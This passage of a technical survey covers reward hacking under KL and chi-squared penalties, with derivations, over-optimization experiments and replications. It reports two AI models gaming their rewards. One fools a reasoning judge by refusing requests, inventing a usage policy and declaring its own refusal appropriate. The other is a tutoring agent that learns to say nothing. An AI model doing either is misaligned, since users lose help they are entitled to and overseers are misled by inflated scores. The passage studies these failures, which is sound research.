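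To derive their bound, shift and scale both rewards so that each has mean zero and variance one under the reference, and call the results Ũ and Ṽ. The combination Ũ − rṼ also has mean zero, and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By Cauchy–Schwarz, its average under a new policy is at most √((1 − r²)χ²(π‖π0)). Rearranging,

( E_π[V] − E_π0[V] )/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [ ( E_π[U] − E_π0[U] )/σ_U − √( (1 − r²) χ²(π‖π0) ) ],

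where σ_U and σ_V are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference. The policy with the best guarantee maximizes

E_π[U] − σ_U √(1 − r²) × √χ²(π‖π0).

The penalty strength falls slowly as the correlation rises. It is 0.87σ_U for r = 0.5, 0.44σ_U for r = 0.9, and still 0.14σ_U for r = 0.99. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a weaker correlation does not promise larger gains, despite the factor 1/r, because the right side of the bound can't exceed √χ²(π‖π0) × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. The factor multiplying √χ²(π‖π0) is 0.63 for r = 0.9 and 0.27 for r = 0.5.

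The guaranteed improvement can also be zero. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards, but no policy has a positive guarantee. Keeping the reference policy is then optimal under their objective, which avoids reward hacking but improves neither reward.

The guarantee is much more useful in the running example. The best policy under this objective gives a good answer 97.9% of the time and the exploit 2.1%. Its true reward is guaranteed to be at least 0.47 and is actually 0.77, compared with 0.09 for the reference policy.

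### Penalizing the states that a policy visits

In sequential problems, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits, with later visits weighted less. A policy's total discounted reward is proportional to its average reward under this distribution, so the derivation above applies unchanged.

RLHF-style penalties instead compare the two policies' action probabilities in each state. Small differences in these probabilities can accumulate over many steps. Suppose the reference leaves a good state with probability 0.001 per step, the new policy leaves it with probability 0.002, and neither ever returns. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.0004 per step. But if both start in the good state and each step counts 0.1% less than the one before, the share of time spent there, weighted this way,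 is 50% for the reference and 33% for the new policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no penalty on average action divergence, however the designer scales it, can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

The distinction disappears for a language model that writes a single response, because the prompt is the only state and the response is the only action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to matter for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

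Computing the occupancy measure directly is infeasible in large problems, so Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's visits from the reference policy's. The network's output estimates the log density ratio. ORPO uses this estimate to calculate a penalty, which it subtracts from the reward at each step.

### Results in four environments

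Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in three simulators and in RLHF. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. Without a penalty, self-driving cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps so that the cars already on it could drive faster. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political damage caused by restrictions. In the glucose simulator, the policy controlled insulin for patients with diabetes, and the proxy gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to their health. For RLHF, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward.

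The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
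| KL, visited states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | n/a |
| Chi-squared, visited states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | n/a |
| KL, visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a |
| Chi-squared, visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to reward hacking. Whether the penalty compared action probabilities or visits mattered more than which divergence it used. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, penalties on action probabilities did no better than the reference, while penalties on visits helped considerably.

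The advantage of chi-squared over KL is less clear. Chi-squared did better in all three simulators when the penalty compared both states and actions, but KL with a penalty on states alone had the best result in the pandemic simulator. In RLHF, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27), though the chi-squared runs varied less (0.07). Chi-squared also tended to work for a wider range of penalty strengths. This is useful because the table reports each method at its best strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true reward, and a designer normally can't do that.

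### Chi-squared preference optimization

In 2024, Huang and co-authors proposed a chi-squared penalty for RLHF as part of chi-squared preference optimization, a method similar to direct preference optimization. Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as mainly theoretical. It addresses the limited coverage of preference data, whereas their own work concerns any misspecified reward.

Both methods need a formula that connects rewards to density ratios. For a KL penalty, the reward is β log w plus a constant. If the designer adds half the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence, the best policy satisfies

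U(a) = β( w(a) + log w(a) ) + constant.

The logarithm keeps every probability positive, and the linear term heavily penalizes large density ratios. For an action to become 1,000 times as likely as under the reference, its reward must exceed that of an action whose probability stays the same by 6.9β under the KL penalty, and by about 1,006β under the combined penalty.

### The worst reward with a given correlation

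Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is valid but leaves room for improvement. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation, mean and variance under the reference. They use Lagrange multipliers, but the result also follows from splitting the true reward into two parts:

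Ṽ = rŨ + √(1 − r²) W.

Here W has mean zero and variance one under the reference and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The designer knows the first part, and an adversary chooses W. Chi-squared is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference. The part of w − 1 that is proportional to Ũ accounts for E_π[Ũ]² of it, and W can exploit only the rest. The worst case is therefore

E_π[V] = E_π0[V] + σ_V × [ r E_π[Ũ] − √(1 − r²) × √( χ²(π‖π0) − E_π[Ũ]² ) ].

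Under this formula, a policy whose density ratio increases linearly with the proxy reward has no penalty. In the running example, we get the best policy by multiplying each reference probability by U and rescaling.

| Rule | P(good) | P(exploit) | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best KL guarantee (keep the reference) | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.979 | 0.021 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
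| Liu and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The third guarantee is exact partly because the example has only three actions, so only two possible true rewards have the required mean, variance and correlation. With thousands of actions, the adversary has far more rewards to choose from, and the worst case may be much worse than the truth.

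Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO in the same four environments and in a small grid world. Their method had better worst-case returns, which is not surprising because it optimizes them directly, and it remained competitive on the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, they also drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations. Over a wide range of correlations, their policies' rewards were higher on average and varied less than ORPO's, although the differences in average reward shrank when the correlation was low.

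Part of the improvement came from better estimates of the density ratio. In ORPO's original implementation, the network that estimates this ratio received too little training, and the policy still visited some states that the reference never did. Training the network longer made ORPO more robust too.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as vehicle speed and commuting time, with unknown, nonnegative weights. The designer can see from the adversary's choice of weights which features the policy neglects. This version did best when the features were right, but it lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on features absent from training.

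### Estimating the correlation

All of these guarantees depend on the correlation r under the reference, which in turn depends on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a reward model's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, r is at least 1 − ε. But an estimate of that error from a small sample can miss rare, severe errors.

If a sample of reference answers in the running example contains no exploit, the proxy and true rewards agree on every sampled answer, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the penalty disappears. The resulting policy always chooses the exploit and has a true reward of −10. A quantilizer with q fixed at 0.1 would choose the exploit only 1% of the time.

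Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This procedure doesn't require the true reward, but a high worst-case return under an assumed correlation is no evidence that the assumption is correct.

### Long outputs

Chi-squared also grows very quickly with the length of a response. If a policy changes each token's distribution independently of the others, the tokens' KL divergences add, while their values of 1 + χ² multiply. For example, a response might consist of binary choices, where the reference picks each option half the time and the new policy picks the first option 60% of the time.

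| Number of choices | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 49.5 |
| 1,000 | 20.1 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |

For 1,000 choices, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound allows the average error to rise by more than 300 million standard deviations. If the policy changes every choice equally, it can raise the first option's probability from 50% to only about 52.4% while keeping chi-squared below 10.

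The chi-squared divergence is also hard to estimate at this length. It equals the average density ratio under the new policy, minus one. A typical response from the new policy has a density ratio of around 6 × 10⁸, but the average is 10¹⁷ because of responses too rare to appear in any realistic sample. An estimate from sampled responses would therefore be far too low.

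## Experiments on KL penalties and over-optimized rewards

The guarantees for KL and chi-squared penalties depend on facts about the proxy error that a developer can rarely check. Experimenters avoid this problem by treating a large model's score as the true reward and training smaller models to predict it. They then optimize a small model's score and measure how the large model's score changes.

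### Over-optimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reward, which plays the role of V. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimized the proxies with best-of-N sampling and with reinforcement learning.

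The gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy reward continued to rise. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and let the initial policy's gold score be zero. The fitted curves for the gold score are

best-of-N: d(A − B d)

reinforcement learning: d(A − B log d),

where the constants A and B depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-N curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at e² ≈ 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with values up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, where its slope is infinite.

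B fell smoothly as the proxy reward models grew, so larger ones tolerated more optimization. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to different amounts of over-optimization.

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. At the same KL divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy rewards than unpenalized ones but not measurably higher gold scores, so the extra proxy reward was all error. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier in training, much as stopping early would have. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

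The penalty can still be useful, because a developer has to stop training at some point. In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, penalized policies ended up far better than unpenalized ones. That experiment compared policies at the end of training, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence.

The gold labels in this set-up were correct by construction, so the proxy's errors came from limited data, limited model size and poor extrapolation, not from answers that fooled the judges. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study. If a KL penalty mainly protected against errors from learning on a finite sample, we would expect it to help here, but it did no better than early stopping.

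### Later replications

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as direct preference optimization. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting the objective for answer length did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

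*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied the penalty strength for a one-billion-parameter model that summarizes Reddit posts. Stronger penalties kept the model closer to the reference but also limited what it could learn. The highest gold score came from a different method, which suppresses training updates where the reward model seems unreliable. The paper argues that this is because a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a theoretical analysis of training with an imperfect answer checker.

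In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, then used these models' scores as the reward for training others, such as Llama-3.1-8B. When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, the gold score rose and then fell, as in the 2022 experiment. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty by default because they had not found that adding one improved performance.

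With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold score stayed high because the trained model had learned to fool the gold judge. It refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then declared its own refusal appropriate. This also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. A plot of the gold score would have looked like a success, because over-optimization curves show only the errors that the gold judge can detect.

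### The reward gain of the best policy

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate how much reward a policy can gain for a given KL divergence. Their result follows from Dymetman's relation between the best policies for two penalty strengths. If one of the penalties is infinitely strong, its best policy is the reference, and the relation becomes

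E_πβ[U] − E_π0[U] = β [ KL(π_β‖π0) + KL(π0‖π_β) ].

In the running example of the ordinary, good and exploiting answers, the two divergences at β = 1 are 0.079 and 0.062. Their sum, 0.141, equals the rise in expected proxy reward from 0.102 to 0.243.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues present the identity as disproving an earlier belief that the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. That seems too strong, because the identity gives a gain of exactly σ√(2KL) when rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

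The gain can also be written as a covariance under the reference. For any score r,

E_πβ[r] − E_π0[r] = Cov_π0( r, exp(U/β)/Z ).

This holds because exp(U/β)/Z is the density ratio, whose average under the reference is one. When r = U, a developer can predict the gain in proxy reward before training by sampling answers from the base model and scoring them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, although weak penalties required more.

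With r = V, the same formula predicts the gain in true reward, provided that someone can judge the sampled answers correctly. The prediction can still be wrong if the sample misses rare errors. At β = 0.25 in the running example, if a tenth of the sampled answers were good and none were exploits, the formula would predict a gain of 0.76, but the true reward falls by 2.70.

### The loss from a wrong proxy

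Let π_V be the reference tilted by the true reward and π_U the reference tilted by the proxy, both with the same β, and let w_V and w_U be their density ratios. Applying the covariance formula to each policy and subtracting gives the true reward lost by using the proxy:

E_πV[V] − E_πU[V] = Cov_π0( V, w_V − w_U ).

Since U = V + Δ, the two density ratios are related by

w_U = w_V × exp(Δ/β) / E_πV[exp(Δ/β)].

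If Δ is the same for every action, the last factor is one and the loss is zero. Otherwise, a given error distorts the policy more when β is small. In the running example, the loss is 0.06 at β = 1 and 3.47 at β = 0.25.

For bounded rewards, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the loss is at most

(W/β) × (standard deviation of V) × (root-mean-square of Δ),

with both averages under the reference. W is an upper limit on the density ratios, and it can itself grow exponentially in 1/β. This limit grows with the reward error and with 1/β, but the loss itself need not. If the proxy and the true reward agree on which action is best, both policies concentrate on that action as β goes to zero, and the loss disappears. The limit is also very loose. At β = 1 in the running example, the general value of W is 1,000 (one divided by the exploit's reference probability), and the limit is 166.

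The same bound implies that averaging n independently trained reward models makes the loss shrink in proportion to 1/√n, if their errors average to zero for every response. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic biases, which don't average out, to future work.

A reward model can fit its data perfectly and still have a large error. Suppose judges never compare an answer that uses a web search with one written from memory. Adding 100 points to the reward of every answer that uses a search changes none of the predicted preferences between the answers they do compare, so the comparisons can't rule out an error of this size. A policy trained on the resulting reward might search the web for everything.

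### How close training comes to the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the theoretical limit with best-of-N and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In the summarization task, a model with 1 billion parameters summarized Reddit posts. In the safety task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. The table gives the largest reward gain for KL divergences of up to about 9 in the safety task and 8 in the summarization task. The PPO and GRPO results are from the best run in a wide search over training settings.

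| Method | Safety | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |

Best-of-N stayed close to the limit at every KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. The agreement at lower KL divergences is better evidence of best-of-N's performance, because agreement at the upper end of the range is almost guaranteed. The estimated limit uses 10,000 samples per prompt, and as β approaches zero it puts all its weight on the best of them, just as best-of-10,000 does.

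The experiment scored every policy with the reward model used in training, so it measured how well each method optimizes a given reward. It did not test what happens when the reward is wrong.

The gap for PPO and GRPO means that these trained policies are not the exact tilted distributions the theory describes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that a gap is expected because the tilted distribution is the target, and training searches for the closest distribution the network can represent. In Song and Zhu's small tasks, models similarly moved only about a third as far as the nominal β implied.

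The identity behind exponential tilting implies that if a trained policy π has the same KL divergence from the reference as π_β, its expected proxy reward is exactly β KL(π‖π_β) lower than π_β's. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves the version for sequences of decisions, in which the divergences at each step add up.

The change-of-measure guarantees apply to every policy, so a developer can still use them for an imperfectly trained model, though the guaranteed reward is somewhat lower. But results that rely on the tilted form, such as the upper bound of exp(1/β) on the density ratio for rewards between 0 and 1, may not hold for a trained model.

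A policy very near the limit can still behave quite differently from the tilted one. In the running example, best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 0.90 and an expected proxy reward of 0.67, while tilting with the same KL divergence gets 0.69. But tilting chooses the exploit 7% of the time and best-of-10 only 1% of the time, so their true rewards are −0.15 and 0.55, respectively. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning algorithms need to improve, though with a flawed proxy, coming closer to the limit could easily make the policy worse.

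### References that imitate people

The reference for a language model is usually a model trained to predict what people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a small KL divergence from this model does not ensure that the new policy behaves roughly as those people would.

Training a predictor makes KL(person‖predictor) small, and the penalty then makes KL(policy‖predictor) small. Neither limits KL(policy‖person). Suppose the person never takes some action, but the predictor gives it a probability of 1%. KL(person‖predictor) is then 0.01. If a policy takes that action half the time, KL(policy‖predictor) is 1.6, but KL(policy‖person) is infinite.

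A predictor has to give such actions some probability because past behaviour doesn't determine what a person would do in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives more prior weight to shorter programs. For each program that fits the person's past behaviour, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never occurred, and then pursues reward by any means. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the predictor gives it a probability of about one in a million, and a policy can make the switch with a KL divergence of about 14 nats. After that, the policy can continue to pursue reward while adding almost nothing to the divergence.

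More data about the person does surprisingly little to raise the KL limit that would prevent the switch. This is because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, even as others become familiar, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly.

They tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral played the student. Mixtral was also the reference for the KL penalty. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as measured by another model. A fixed penalty strength was hard to tune because the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a high reward or never started to improve. They instead capped the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation at 10 or 20.

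With a KL limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student said nothing in response, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward every time. The agent used much of its KL allowance in the first few turns, and once the conversation had gone silent, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With a limit of 10, the agent was silent less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the agent in 85% of pairs for the limit of 10 and 89% for the limit of 20.

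Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly answer a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. Since log 22,000 is about 10, they infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on a guess about real conversations, not a measurement. The experiment also doesn't confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor, and silence is simple, but not because it maximizes reward.

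In longer conversations with the same limit on total KL divergence, silence was at least as common as in shorter ones, although the average KL divergence per token was lower. A low KL divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that a model still behaves like its reference.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible hypotheses about the person. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses, a policy's KL divergence from this predictor is at least its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to build such a predictor with a practical amount of computation.

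### Training without a penalty

Several recent developers have stopped penalizing KL divergence where a program can check the answers. Lambert lists some of their models, and Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) also cite the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, but warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as judge.

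*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing the KL penalty when training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems made only a small difference for each of three reward designs. The models whose updates Zhu, Alur and Kang compressed to obtain informative PAC-Bayes guarantees were also trained without a KL penalty.

A checkable reward can still be a proxy. Programs that grade mathematics often give some credit for correct formatting, and Ackermann and colleagues found that models may concentrate on the format. Instead of a KL penalty, they penalize the gradient of the expected proxy reward, which measures how sharply that reward changes with the model's parameters. They argue that exploits tend to be narrow peaks, where a small change in the answer would lose the reward. The gradient penalty did better than a KL penalty in RLHF and in mathematics, whether a program or a language model graded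 the answers.

The supporting theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually, and neither assumption obviously holds for text. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not prevent a model from settling on a broad region of wrong answers that the proxy overrates. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* makes the related objection that a reward's sensitivity to the parameters differs from its correctness.

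They also found that regularly resetting the reference led to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate. According to the exact tilting formula, resets only weaken the penalty relative to the original model. The formula does not account for the move to flatter regions, which depends on the path training takes.

### Stability and protection against proxy error

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists three common reasons for a KL penalty: to stabilize training, keep the text fluent and reduce reward hacking. An experiment can support one of these reasons without supporting the others. In TMax, the training recipe for terminal agents, a small penalty lowered the reward but made collapses less severe, a stability benefit that would matter even if the reward were perfect.

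PPO and GRPO also stabilize training by limiting how much each update can change a token's probability relative to a recent version of the model. Liu, Yu and colleagues kept this limit when they set the KL penalty to zero. The limit slows the model's movement but doesn't hold it near the original reference, so the model can still move a long way over many updates. When training succeeds without a KL penalty, this may only show that the limit on each update was enough to keep it stable.

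Tests on mathematics problems also give little evidence about whether a KL penalty protects against over-optimization, because an accurate checker leaves few errors to exploit. A better test compares true rewards at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues did this and found that the penalty had no measurable advantage over stopping early.

A KL penalty can discourage a developer from removing known bad answers. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* points out that once a policy nearly maximizes the penalized objective, making bad outputs rarer must lower that objective. In the running example at β = 1, the best policy chooses the exploit 0.6% of the time. Removing the exploit and rescaling the other probabilities would raise the true reward from 0.17 to 0.23 but lower the penalized objective by 0.006.
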